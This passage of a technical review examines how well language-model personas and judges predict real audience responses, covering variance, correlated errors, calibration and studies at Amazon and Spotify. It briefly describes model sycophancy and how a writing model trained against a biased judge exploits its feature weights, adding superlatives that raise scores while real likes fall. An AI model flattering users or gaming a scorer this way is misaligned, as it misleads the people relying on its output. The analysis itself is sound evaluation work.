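A value of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be. With 100 questions from each of two American surveys, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other. Drawing each answer independently at random from the real answers to that question scored 1.16 and 1.25. This method had an advantage because it used answers from the people it was tested on, which the models never saw. Still, its better scores show how poorly the models covered the range of real people.

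Simulating more people narrowed the gap only slowly, and three of the models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 with 10,000 simulated people for each group of 100 real ones. Kumagae and Kaneko also corrected the models' answers question by question to match the human distributions. This lowered the gap for every model, but not to 1, because correcting each question separately doesn't ensure that a simulated person's answers combine as a real person's do. This failure may not matter to a publisher choosing one headline for everybody. It matters more to a researcher simulating feed users, because each user responds to many posts and the pattern of those responses determines what they see next.

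### Why simulated people agree too much

The evidence mostly suggests that this lack of variation isn't caused by a low sampling temperature, which makes a model repeat its most likely answer. Kumagae and Kaneko varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5, and the coverage gap changed by no more than 0.033 for any model. In the European study, GPT-5-mini ran at its fixed default temperature of 1. When it answered the same question several times as the same person, its answers showed only 12% of the variation that the persona leaves unexplained among real people. Raising the temperature also gives a model no information about which kinds of disagreement are realistic.

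The training text may contain too little writing by people with minority opinions. This is plausible, since some people write much more online than others, but none of these studies tested it by changing the training text. It also can't fully explain the problem if a model can describe a disagreement but fails to reproduce it. The model mentioned earlier, for example, correctly described a 70/30 split but gave the same answer in all 200 calls.

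Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to give the most common answer because it is the most likely to be correct. Suppose that a proportion p of a group holds the majority opinion and the model gives that opinion with probability q. The chance of matching a random member of the group is

r = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Its derivative with respect to q is 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half. The best strategy is therefore to give the majority answer every time. With p = 0.6, answering in proportion to the group's opinions matches 52% of the time, while always giving the majority answer matches 60%.

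The algebra is correct, but it doesn't describe how a language model first learns from text. That stage rewards the model for the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next word. In the same two-answer example, the expected reward is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and this is highest when q = p. A model that put 100% on the majority answer would receive an infinitely large penalty whenever the minority answer came up. Initial training therefore encourages a model to learn the split, and the argument fits better with later training that rewards one preferred response. As support for their hypothesis, Li and colleagues point out that the smallest Llama model was often less accurate and also less uniform than the others. But small models differ from large ones in many ways, so this is weak evidence.

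Developers usually train their models further on human judgements of which responses are better. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites an experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2024) in which this training reduced the diversity of a model's output compared with fine-tuning on example responses. This training is therefore a credible cause, but neither the European study nor the Singaporean one tested it. A direct test would give the same personas and questions to one model before and after this training.

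The best-supported explanation is that models seem to give the answer typical of people with a few of the persona's characteristics. When the European researchers removed the three attributes that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answer to each question, about half of the variation due to the persona disappeared. When they removed only the most influential attribute, the second most influential became the strongest for 13 of the 15 questions. Real people with the same profile also differ because of past experiences, mood and many other things the profile leaves out. This explanation describes the models' answers well, but it doesn't identify which part of their training produced this pattern.

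In Kumagae and Kaneko's tests, using more reasoning or a more expensive model often made the simulated people cover the range of real people somewhat better, but it also made them cluster more tightly around typical answers. Including all of a simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt reduced the gap between simulated and real people in every case, but never by as much as a statistical model fitted to the real answers did.

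### When agreement does no harm

Low variation can be useful for estimating a group's average. In the European study, the models' answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile, while real people's own answers correlated at 0.44 with that average. A model's answer was a better guide to the group than one member's answer because it contained less individual variation. A publisher who only wants to know which opening has the higher average watch time could do well with a panel whose members all gave their group's average.

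This advantage disappears if the personas give the most common answer instead of the average. Suppose two headlines have click rates of 1.0% and 1.5%. Most people click on neither, so personas that answer as the majority of their group would skip both, and the panel would show no difference. Asking for a probability, as Maiorano did, avoids this problem, as does making each persona choose between the headlines. But a forced choice can exaggerate a narrow preference. If 55% of every group prefers headline A, a panel of 20 personas that answer this way would vote 20 to 0 for A.

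### Twenty votes and little more than one opinion

When twenty people make different mistakes, their majority vote can be more accurate than one person's judgment. If each picks the better of two posts 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will pick it about 81% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will pick it only 60% of the time, no more often than one person would.

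To see what happens in between, suppose that n personas each give a score. Each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two personas have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent personas, ρ is zero and this becomes σ² / n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent personas that would produce an equally accurate average:

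effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 personas and a correlation (ρ) of 0.8, the effective number of independent personas is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. With a correlation of 0.2, the same 20 personas would be equivalent to about 4.2 independent ones. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes, where correlation also limits how much extra personas help.

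The 0.8 is an assumption, since Maiorano doesn't report how strongly the personas' errors were correlated. The correlation is likely to be high because all the personas in a panel normally run on the same model, so they share its errors about what people click and any general bias towards positive answers. A different name and age in the prompt may change the answer a little but leave those errors in place.

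If the correlation is this high, a researcher who treats the 20 scores as independent will underestimate the standard error of their average by a factor of √16.2, or about four. An 18 to 2 vote for one post would then be weak evidence that real people prefer it, because a single misjudgement by the model may have produced all 18 votes. El and Zou's 20 personas also ran on one model, and we can't tell how much using 20 of them improved the panel's choices without measuring the correlation.

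Measuring whether personas make the same errors requires real outcomes, because two personas' scores can also correlate when both are right. A validator could first put the scores and the real click rates on the same scale, for example by subtracting the average within each test and dividing by the standard deviation. Each persona's error is then its score minus the real value, and the validator can correlate these errors across many headlines. Each headline needs plenty of impressions, because chance variation in its click rate enters every persona's error and makes the correlation look higher than it is.

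### What a test on engagement would need

The evidence above on variance comes mostly from opinion surveys. It shows that simulated people can give realistic answers on average even when the differences between them are unrealistic, but this problem could be larger or smaller for clicks or watch time. Personas that exaggerate how much religion affects views on abortion might not exaggerate how much religion affects who watches a cooking video.

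A test would have to show randomly chosen versions of an item to people whose group is known. The Upworthy archive isn't enough because it gives only total clicks and impressions for each package. With results for each group, a validator could check whether the panel predicts the group's average response and whether it predicts which version the group prefers.

It also takes a lot of data. Suppose click rates are about 1% and headline A beats headline B by 0.2 percentage points. An experiment needs about 39,000 impressions per headline, or 78,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Now suppose A's lead is 0.2 points larger among younger readers than among older ones. With equal-sized groups, detecting that difference needs about 78,000 impressions per headline in each group, or 310,000 in total. A validator with many smaller experiments can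 instead compare predicted and observed group differences across all of them, as long as the analysis accounts for noise in each one.

Checking the variation within groups requires repeated observations of the same people. A click is either yes or no, so a group's click rate determines the variance of its individual clicks. For example, an audience in which everybody clicks on 1% of headlines at random has the same click rate and variance as one in which 1% of people click on everything and the rest never click. Only a record of how each person responded to many headlines can distinguish the two audiences.

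Watch time is easier to work with because one viewing can last anywhere from a second to the whole video. A platform could show each version of a video to a few thousand people in each group, then compare the distribution of their viewing times with the panel's predictions. This would show whether the panel includes both people who leave immediately and people who stay to the end. The comparison should also include a generic reader that estimates the same distribution directly, since describing how an audience varies may not require simulating its members one at a time.

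## Checking for agreeable and over-active simulated users

Simulated readers can be too easy to please. Developers train chat models to be helpful and polite, so a model may simulate a reader who likes nearly every post, whereas real readers scroll past most of them. This matters little when comparing posts if the model overrates them all equally, but it can make the comparison useless if the model overrates some more than others.

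People often call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. An engagement judge would be sycophantic if it scored a headline higher because the prompt said the user had written it. A persona that likes everything isn't necessarily sycophantic, since the prompt may not reveal which answer the user hopes for. The table separates sycophancy from three faults that resemble it.

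| Fault | Example in a simulated audience | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A headline scores higher when the prompt says it is the user's own | Chat assistants |
| Approving of most content | Personas show interest in dull posts as well as good ones | Simulated customers, compared with real ones |
| Acting too often | Personas like, share or buy more often than people do | Simulated users, compared with platform logs |
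| Favouring the model's own style | A headline scores higher after the same model has rewritten it | Models that grade text |

### Customers who don't buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with real decisions. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents seeking a partner for their adult child, and 793 of the conversations ended in a payment.

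Chen stopped each sampled conversation at up to three points, gave a model the parent's profile and the conversation so far, and had it write the parent's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The parent was considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, one real parent wrote "Busy" at a point where the simulated parent asked about the price.

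The next table gives the average bias, which is the simulated score minus the real one:

| Simulator | Parents who didn't pay | Parents who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with a persona | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek with a persona | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Claude, told that it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

The extra instruction removed most of the error for non-buyers but made the simulated buyers too reluctant. The gap between the two columns fell only from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that a prompt can't fix the problem, because the model can't identify who should lose interest.

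That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show such a gap. Suppose that 100 parents have had identical conversations so far, and that the next message scores 3 for the half who will eventually pay and 1 for the rest. The simulator can't distinguish the two groups from identical conversations, so at best it writes a message that scores 3 half of the time and 1 the other half, whichever parent it is simulating. Its average of 2 is right for the whole group, but 1 too high for the non-buyers and 1 too low for the buyers.

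The last row of the table looks much like this. Weighted by the shares of non-buyers and buyers in all 2,790 conversations, Claude's average bias was +0.31 with the ordinary prompt and about +0.02 with the extra instruction. The instruction also lowered both columns by nearly the same amount, so it may have corrected the general eagerness and left only the difficulty of telling from an unfinished conversation who will buy. Chen could check this by having people read the same conversations and predict the next message, which would show how large the gap is for human forecasters.

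With the same weighting, about 22.5% of real messages and 13.5% of simulated ones show resistance. The ordinary simulator was clearly too agreeable, though the gap is smaller than among non-buyers alone.

Another of Chen's results avoids this problem because it groups messages by what the sales agent had just written, which the simulator could see. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real messages and 75.2% of simulated ones showed the parent considering the purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. The simulated parents were far too receptive to pitches but responded to neutral questions much as real parents did. A sales agent trained on them would learn to pitch more often than real parents' reactions justify.

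All of this comes from one service, and models assigned all the scores without a check by human raters. Chen did rescore 150 conversations with another company's model, and the bias was somewhat larger for both groups.

### Too many actions, or the wrong ones

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Jiawei Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logs from 200 users of the video app Kuaishou. Each model predicted how a user would respond to a video, product or advertisement, given the user's profile and past behaviour. Real users took fewer than 10% of the actions open to them, such as liking or sharing. Two of the models, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash, overestimated engagement "by 40-60%".

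That wording fits two very different results. If the real rate is 9%, a relative overestimate of 40 to 60% means the models predicted a rate of about 13 to 14%, while an overestimate of 40 to 60 percentage points means they predicted 49 to 69%.

People attempting the same task also predict too much activity. Three human annotators made predictions for a sample of the videos, with a precision of 43.24% (the share of their predicted actions that happened) and a recall of 64.31% (the share of real actions that they predicted). Dividing recall by precision gives about 1.49 predicted actions for each real one, so the annotators predicted roughly 49% more actions than the users took. If the models' overestimate of 40 to 60% is also relative, it is about the same size, and part of it may come from having to give a yes-or-no answer about a rare event.

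Chen and colleagues also compared real and simulated messages to customer service. Real customers were often angry and wrote about refunds and fake products, while simulated ones were mostly neutral or positive and used phrases like "Could you" and "Please". The real customers may have been even angrier, because the researchers had removed hateful and violent content from the logs. The simulated users also varied less than real users in how often they took each action. Chen and colleagues describe the whole pattern as a drift towards a "positive average person".

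A simulated user can do too little of one thing and too much of another. Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT A/B*, sent 1,000 agents with personas to shop on Amazon's live website, half of them with the existing list of search filters and half with a shorter one. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the existing list, their sessions compare with those of a million human customers as follows:

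| Average per session | Human customers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 |
| Products opened | 6.96 | 1.87 |
| Filters used | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 |

The agents took fewer than half as many actions as people did, yet bought about 30% more often. Their instructions probably explain much of this. Each agent had a shopping task, such as finding a smart speaker for under $40, while some human visitors presumably came only to look around. The researchers also capped each agent's session at 20 actions.

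Lu and colleagues report that the agents bought significantly more with the shorter list (414 purchases against 403, chi-square = 5.51). However, if these are the numbers of agents who made a purchase out of 500 in each group, an ordinary chi-square test gives about 0.8, with a p-value of about 0.37, so the difference could easily be chance. A parallel experiment with two million real customers reportedly pointed in the same direction, but the directions would match by chance half of the time.

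A limit on actions can also hide the effect a researcher wants to measure. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network to see whether users do more when an algorithm picks their posts than when the feed is chronological. Each active user ran on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and saw ten posts per round. When users could take at most 12 actions, they averaged 11.2 to 11.4 actions with every feed, so the feeds looked equally engaging. When the researchers raised the limit to 20, the averages were 15.6 for the chronological feed and 16.9 for one of the two algorithms, a significant difference.

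Sarangi and colleagues thought it implausible that their simulated users took more than 16 actions on ten posts, so they tried to reduce the number with prompts. Strictly instructing the model to act realistically reduced it to between 10 and 11. When the model also had to reason before acting, the number fell to about 2.1, and the difference between the feeds disappeared. New posts also fell from 28% of actions to 3%. Two actions sounds more believable than sixteen, but the study has no human logs for comparison, so it can't show which prompt produced more realistic users.

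### Favouring the model's own style

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. It matters when a model scores text written by itself or a closely related model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites Panickssery and colleagues (2024) on self-preference, along with later studies in which judges favoured text from other models in their own family.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's text may actually be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is the worse one, and comparing this with a baseline. The baseline is how often the judge picks an equally bad answer from a model of similar ability. If the two rates are 40% and 35%, self-preference accounts for only 5 percentage points, and the other 35 are ordinary bad judgement.

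*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removes writing style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list. When the judges didn't know which model had made each selection, self-preference disappeared. With labels, they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false.

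An engagement judge should therefore never learn who wrote a post. Hiding the author may not be enough for headlines, though, because headlines do have a style, and this experiment can't show how models respond to a style like their own. Also, the models in these tests were grading answers, and a model playing a bored commuter may weigh style differently.

### Which biases cancel

Whether a bias matters depends on whether it affects both posts equally. We can write the judge's score for a post x as

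S(x) = A(x) + b + w × f(x)

Here A(x) is the post's real appeal, b is a constant that the judge adds to every post, f(x) is the amount of some feature in the text, and w is the extra weight that the judge gives to that feature. For two posts, the difference in scores is

S(x₁) − S(x₂) = A(x₁) − A(x₂) + w × (f(x₁) − f(x₂))

The constant b has disappeared, but the feature weight w remains unless both posts contain the same amount of the feature.

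Suppose a plain post would get 30 likes per 1,000 views, and each superlative added to it, such as "best" or "incredible", reduces that by one. The judge's score is the true number of likes plus 200, plus another 3 for each superlative. The plain post scores 30 + 200 = 230. A version with two superlatives would get only 28 likes but scores 28 + 200 + 6 = 234, so the judge ranks the worse post higher. Without the extra 3 points per superlative, the scores would be 230 and 228, and the judge would rank the posts correctly despite overestimating likes about eightfold.

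Suppose a developer trains a model to write posts that score well. Each extra superlative raises the score by 2, so training will favour adding more. Adding ten raises the score from 230 to 250, which looks like an improvement to the developer, but real likes fall from 30 to 20. Training cannot exploit the much larger constant, because no change to the text affects it.

Chen's sales conversations suggest that real simulators have such feature weights. The share of messages that showed the parent considering the purchase was 29.9 points too high after a pitch and 1.2 points too high after a neutral question. Using that share to compare the two would bias the result by 28.7 points in favour of the pitch. Qwen3-8B's tendency to choose headlines with question marks is another example. Self-preference is also a feature weight, where the feature is similarity to the judge's own writing. In El and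 Zou's training, both posts in a pair came from the same writer, so any preference for that writer's general style would have cancelled out, but a preference for a habit that appeared in only one of the posts would not.

The constant doesn't cancel when the goal is to predict how many likes a post will get. It can also hide the difference between two posts by pushing both scores to the top of the scale. If the judge can only answer "like" or "ignore" and answers "like" to both, the posts tie, however different their real appeal. The limit of 12 actions in the simulation by Sarangi and colleagues hid the difference between feeds in a similar way.

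### Practical checks

The prompt should let the simulated user ignore the post. El and Zou's personas had to like one of two posts, so a vote of 14 to 6 would look like a clear preference even if none of the 20 would normally have liked either. If they could answer "neither", the vote might be 1 to 0, with 19 personas choosing neither. That result reflects the level of interest more accurately, but it leaves almost nothing to compare. A separate probability for each post is more useful, and Jung and An's "click" or "skip" prompt gives one.

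The validator can then compare these probabilities, or the simulated action rates, with logs. Each kind of action should be compared separately, since Amazon's simulated shoppers searched too little and bought too much. The validator should also compare rates within groups of posts, because an average over all posts can be right while the judge overrates one kind and underrates another. It should group posts by something known before people responded, such as topic, style or the judge's own prediction. For example, if the judge gives certain posts a 5% chance of a like, about 5% of their views should lead to one. Grouping posts by how well they eventually did recreates the problem in Chen's comparison of buyers and non-buyers, where even a perfect simulator seems to overrate the failures.

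When a judge compares two posts, it should see them in both orders. Suppose it picks post A with 77% probability when A comes first and 31% when A comes second. The average is 54%, so the judge slightly prefers A once the advantage of coming first has cancelled out. A validator who recorded only the more likely pick in each order would see one win for each post and miss this preference.

The validator can find feature weights by holding the content fixed and changing the style. For example, it can take a few hundred posts, write a plain and an enthusiastic version of each with the same facts and length, and compare the judge's scores. If the judge's own model and an unrelated one each write a set of enthusiastic versions, comparing the scores of the two sets also gives a first test of self-preference, provided that human raters find them equally good. A higher score for enthusiasm is a bias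 only if it overstates how much real readers prefer the enthusiastic versions, so the validator still needs an experiment that shows some of these versions to people.

Anyone using the judge to train a writing model should repeat this test on posts from late in training. Those posts may each contain ten superlatives, while posts in the original validation had one or two, and a judge that was accurate on the original posts may be badly wrong about the new ones.

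## Checking the size of predicted effects and correcting it with human data

Pair accuracy doesn't measure how well a judge predicts the size of a treatment effect. Researchers at Amazon and Spotify have compared simulated treatment effects with those measured in real experiments. Amazon's simulated customers reacted much too strongly to changes, while the model tested at Spotify predicted less than half of the real effect. Both groups then used human data to correct the predicted sizes.

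### Simulated customers at Amazon

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past marketing A/B tests, which show each person one of two versions at random and compare the outcomes. Each test compared the click-through rates of an existing marketing message on a shopping site and a new one with different text, images or layout. For each test, they created 1,000 simulated customers, or agents, each with the profile of a real customer who had taken part in that test. A general-purpose language model then predicted how each agent would respond to each version.

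The simulated effect missed the observed one by 0.089 on average. This appears to be a relative change, which would make the average miss about 9% of the click rate, several times the median real effect. The mean squared error, after subtracting the noise in the real results, was 0.0222. Its square root, about 0.15, is well above the average miss, so a few tests probably had very large errors.

Errors of this size distort decisions. Hut and Masoero sorted the results by the probability that the new version was better. A probability above 0.66 meant launching it, one below 0.33 meant it was harmful, and anything between was inconclusive. The simulation led to the same decision as the real test 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Suppose real customers clicked 0.3% more on the new version, with a standard error of 1%. The probability that it is better is then about 0.62, which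 is inconclusive. If the simulated agents clicked 5% more, with the same standard error, the probability would be nearly 1 and the decision would be to launch.

### Getting the direction right 70% of the time

The simulation predicted the direction of the observed effect in 70% of tests. This share is called sign accuracy, and it sounds useful until we compare it with other ways of predicting the direction:

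| Forecast | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.50 |
| Always "positive" | 0.57 |
| Agents that each saw one version | 0.65 |
| A second run of the same experiment with real customers | 0.69 |
| Agents that each saw both versions | 0.70 |

The best simulation predicted the sign of the effect correctly in about 47 tests, while always guessing "positive" would have been correct in 38. The two forecasts differ only in tests where the simulation predicted a negative effect, so the gain of nine must come from those. If the simulation was right in 12 of 15 such tests, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.04). If it was right in 17 of 25, the gain would be the same, but chance would be more plausible (p ≈ 0.11). Hut and Masoero report only the total number of correct signs. They also note that the simulation predicted positive effects too often. This bias alone raises the score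 when most of the real effects are positive.

The real results are also noisy. If customers' clicks give the right sign with probability q, two runs of an experiment agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 0.69 therefore implies q ≈ 0.81. The noise ceiling is about 0.81 if all the tests were equally noisy, and between 0.69 and 0.81 if they weren't. A ceiling of 0.69 applies only to forecasts that are no more informative than a second experiment.

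The estimate of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.06, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.82. This covers almost the whole range between the score for always guessing "positive" and the score for knowing the true effects, so the result is compatible with a useful judge but is weak evidence for one. A true score of 0.70 would mean that the simulation predicts direction as well as repeating the experiment on real customers, which is hard to believe when it gets the sizes so wrong.

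Hut and Masoero also scored the agents' confidence with 1 − |p − q|, where p is now the probability from the real test that the new version is better, and q is the same probability from the simulation. The agents averaged 0.70, whereas answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.75. An overconfident forecast can score lower than an answer of 0.5 even when it has the direction right. For example, when p is 0.6, an answer of 0.99 scores 0.61 and an answer of 0.5 scores 0.9.

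### The error that more agents can't remove

The error in a simulated effect has two parts:

simulated effect − true effect = (effect if all customers were simulated − true effect) + (effect from the agents used − effect if all customers were simulated)

Hut and Masoero call the first bracket approximation error and the second subsampling error. Suppose a new banner raises real customers' clicks by 1%. Simulating every customer would give an increase of 8%, and the 1,000 agents happen to give 9%. The approximation error is then 7 percentage points and the subsampling error is 1 point. Simulating more customers reduces the subsampling error but doesn't change the approximation error.

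Approximation error may arise because a profile leaves out things like the customer's mood or what they came to buy. Hut and Masoero therefore assume, among other things, that the persona is complete. This assumption is stronger than necessary for estimating an average effect, because it is enough for the simulation to get the average response of customers with each profile right.

Showing both versions to every agent reduces the subsampling error, because each agent's general readiness to click cancels out of the comparison. With n agents, responses with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between an agent's two responses, the variance of the estimated effect is

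4σ² / n if half of the agents see each version

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n if every agent sees both

In the Amazon tests, the paired design made standard errors about 2.4 times smaller. If both designs used the same number of agents, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65. Some of the gain comes from collecting twice as many responses, and with equal numbers the factor would be 1.7.

A simulation can show the same customer both banners, each time as a fresh visitor. A real experiment can't, because a customer who has seen one banner is no longer a fresh visitor when the other appears. The simulation should start again for each banner, because an agent with both in its context can compare them directly. Real customers in the test never did that, and it might exaggerate the difference between the banners.

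Choosing how many agents to sample from each group can also improve efficiency. The most efficient sample takes more agents from large groups and from groups whose members vary more. For clicks, Hut and Masoero expect a gain of only a few percent, because all groups have low click rates and similar amounts of variation. For revenue, where a few customers spend far more than the rest, they estimate a gain of two to five times. None of these methods reduces the approximation error, so an estimate can be very precise but still wrong.

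### Calibrating on the weeks before a test

To reduce the approximation error, Hut and Masoero calibrated the agents on the same customers' behaviour before the test, when everyone saw the old version and the company already knew who had clicked. They simulated this period without giving the model the real clicks, and used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers, to map the simulated responses to the real ones. They then applied the same curve to the simulated responses from the test.

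Suppose 40% of agents click the old banner and 50% click the new one. In the earlier period, 3% of the customers whose agents clicked really did so, compared with 1% of the others. The calibrated click rates are

old banner: 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.8%

new banner: 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.0%

The effect shrinks from 10 percentage points to 0.2.

On 16 of the 67 tests, calibration made the squared error about 77 times smaller, so the typical error, which is its square root, became about nine times smaller. This large improvement is little evidence that the agents can tell good banners from bad ones. In the example, calibration multiplies every effect by 0.02, the difference between 3% and 1%, so it can't change which banner wins. The real effects were mostly small, so predicting no effect in any test might also have come close, but Hut and Masoero don't report that comparison.

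The curve also comes from differences between customers rather than between banners. It can show that frequent shoppers click more than others on the old banner, but using it to predict the effect of a new banner requires the separate assumption that the same curve applies when the banner changes.

### What calibration has to assume

Persson and colleagues at Spotify set out the assumptions formally. They borrow the idea of a surrogate from medical statistics, where a quick measurement such as tumour size may stand in for a slow one such as survival. Here the surrogate is the model's prediction.

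Let W be the version (0 for the old one and 1 for the new one), X a person's background, Y the person's real response and Y* the model's prediction. Let P be 0 for the human data, which contain both Y and Y*, and 1 for the simulated data, which contain only Y*. The calibration function is the average real response among cases with a given background and prediction:

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*, P = 0]

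Surrogacy means that the version tells us nothing more about the real response once we know the background and the prediction:

Y ⊥ W | X, Y*

Here ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Comparability means that the same prediction corresponds to the same real response in the human data and in the setting we want to simulate:

Y ⊥ P | X, Y*

The human data must also cover the backgrounds and predictions that occur in the simulation. If all this holds, the true effect τ is the difference between the calibrated averages:

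τ = E[μ(X, Y*) | W = 1, P = 1] − E[μ(X, Y*) | W = 0, P = 1]

Human click data can correct model predictions that are on the wrong scale. Suppose headlines with a predicted click rate of 1.0% actually get 0.8%, and those with a predicted rate of 1.5% get 1.0%. The predicted effect of replacing a headline from the first group with one from the second is then 0.5 percentage points before calibration and 0.2 after.

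Suppose that a quarter of the headlines with a prediction of 1.5% are questions. Questions get 0.7% and the rest get 1.1%, so the average is still 1.0%. If the new headline is a question, the calibrated estimate is still a gain of 0.2 points, but the real effect is a loss of 0.1 points. Surrogacy fails here because knowing that the headline is a question would have improved the forecast.

Amazon's calibration data contain only the old version of each banner, so they can't reveal this kind of failure. As Persson and colleagues point out, a model trained on the results of past experiments is more likely to satisfy surrogacy than one trained only on ordinary browsing logs, provided the new version resembles those in its training data.

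Even when the headlines stay the same, a curve fitted to Upworthy's visitors in 2014 may not suit another site's visitors today, and a new model version or a reworded prompt can change what a given score means.

### Why several answers are better than one

A language model can give a different number each time it answers. We can write one prediction as Y* = θ + ε, where θ is the average the model would give over many answers and ε is the random part, with variance σ². If θ carries the useful information, a single answer hides some of it. The calibration then finds only a weak relationship between predictions and clicks, and shrinks the effect too much. When the relationship is linear and the noise is equal everywhere, the calibrated effect shrinks by the factor

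R = V / (V + σ² / K)

where V is the variance of θ among cases with the same background and K is the number of answers that the researcher averages. With V = 1 and σ² = 3, one answer gives R = 0.25 and ten give about 0.77. Persson and colleagues ran a simulation with deliberately heavy noise and a true effect of 0.30. The calibrated effect averaged about 0.02 with one answer and 0.28 with 200.

A higher temperature adds noise, while a very low one may make the model give the same answer for headlines it would otherwise distinguish.

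### Question headlines at Upworthy

Persson and colleagues applied the method to 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They averaged ten answers from gpt-4o-mini for each headline and tried three ways of fitting the calibration function. They calibrated each test's prediction without using data from that test. In the table, effects are changes in the click rate in percentage points, and the t-statistic is the difference from the human effect divided by its standard error.

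| Estimate | Effect of a question headline | Share of the human effect | t-statistic of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% | – |
| Model, uncalibrated | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear regression | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |

After nonparametric calibration with the two tree-based methods, the remaining gap is within sampling error, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that this calibration "closes the gap". For the random forest, the gap is 0.037 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to +0.10, so the calibration may have recovered the whole effect or may still be missing most of it.

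The estimates also varied more than they should in theory. The effect estimated with boosted trees was about −0.10 points with five answers per headline and −0.072 with ten. More answers should bring the estimate closer to the human effect, so the better result with five was probably luck.

Persson and colleagues suggest that the uncalibrated effect was so small because the answers were noisy, but the formula for R describes a calibrated effect. Random noise in individual answers doesn't shrink the difference between two plain averages, because it raises answers as often as it lowers them. More likely, gpt-4o-mini underestimated how much readers disliked question headlines, as most of the prompted models did in Jung and An's tests.

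It's also unclear how much the model contributed to the calibrated result. The calibration function took headline length as an input, and question headlines may differ in length from others. The function could have learned from human clicks that some lengths do worse, and so recovered part of the effect from length alone. Fitting the same function without the model's predictions would show how much they add.

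### Why passing on old tests isn't enough

If surrogacy holds, the calibrated predictions should be right on average for each version:

E[Y − μ(X, Y*) | W = w] = 0 for w = 0 and w = 1

A researcher can check this on past experiments by fitting μ to some of them and measuring the average error on the rest. Persson and colleagues fitted it to their earliest 333 tests and checked it on the latest 84, pooling the two kinds of headline. Linear regression failed, with an average error of 0.20 points (3.8 standard errors). The boosted trees (0.070 points, 1.4 standard errors) and the random forest (0.079 points, 1.6 standard errors) passed.

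Those last two errors are still more than 60% as large as the human effect. They do less harm than their size suggests, because an error that is equal for both versions cancels in the comparison. But for the same reason, a pooled check can miss an error that affects only the question headlines.

Passing also depends on which kinds of change the past tests included. Suppose a publisher's tests have varied headline length and punctuation, and the calibration is accurate for both. The next headline names an actor who became famous last week, after the model's training data ended. The model predicts a rate of 1.0% with or without the name, but the real rates are 3.0% with it and 1.0% without it. The old results could not have exposed this problem, because all the names in those headlines were familiar from the training data.

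Persson and colleagues also derive a limit on the error from poor overlap between the human and simulated data. If every outcome lies between −B and B, the error is at most 2B(TV₀ + TV₁), where TV₀ and TV₁ measure how much the two sets of data differ for each version, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Comparing the early and late Upworthy tests gave a limit of 3.30, or 330 percentage points. This was uninformative because two effects on click rates can't differ by more than 200 points. The actual error was at most 0.013 points.

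They conclude that an experiment on a model gives correct results only if certain assumptions hold, whereas the design of an experiment on people is enough to make its results correct. Those assumptions are hardest to check for the most original ideas, which are the ones a publisher would most like to forecast cheaply.

### Too strong at Amazon, too weak at Upworthy

The Amazon agents exaggerated effects and gpt-4o-mini understated one, but the two studies asked their models for different things. Amazon's model answered as a particular customer, and in the paper's example it had to answer yes or no to whether that customer would click the banner. The Spotify researchers asked for a typical reader's click rate in whole hundredths of a percentage point, and their prompt gave 0.80% as an example.

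A yes-or-no answer can turn a slight preference into a large effect, as can a forced choice between headlines. If a new banner makes every agent slightly more interested, many may switch from no to yes at once. A model that forecasts a rate can change its forecast by a small amount, such as from 0.80% to 0.78%, and including a realistic rate in the prompt discourages extreme answers.

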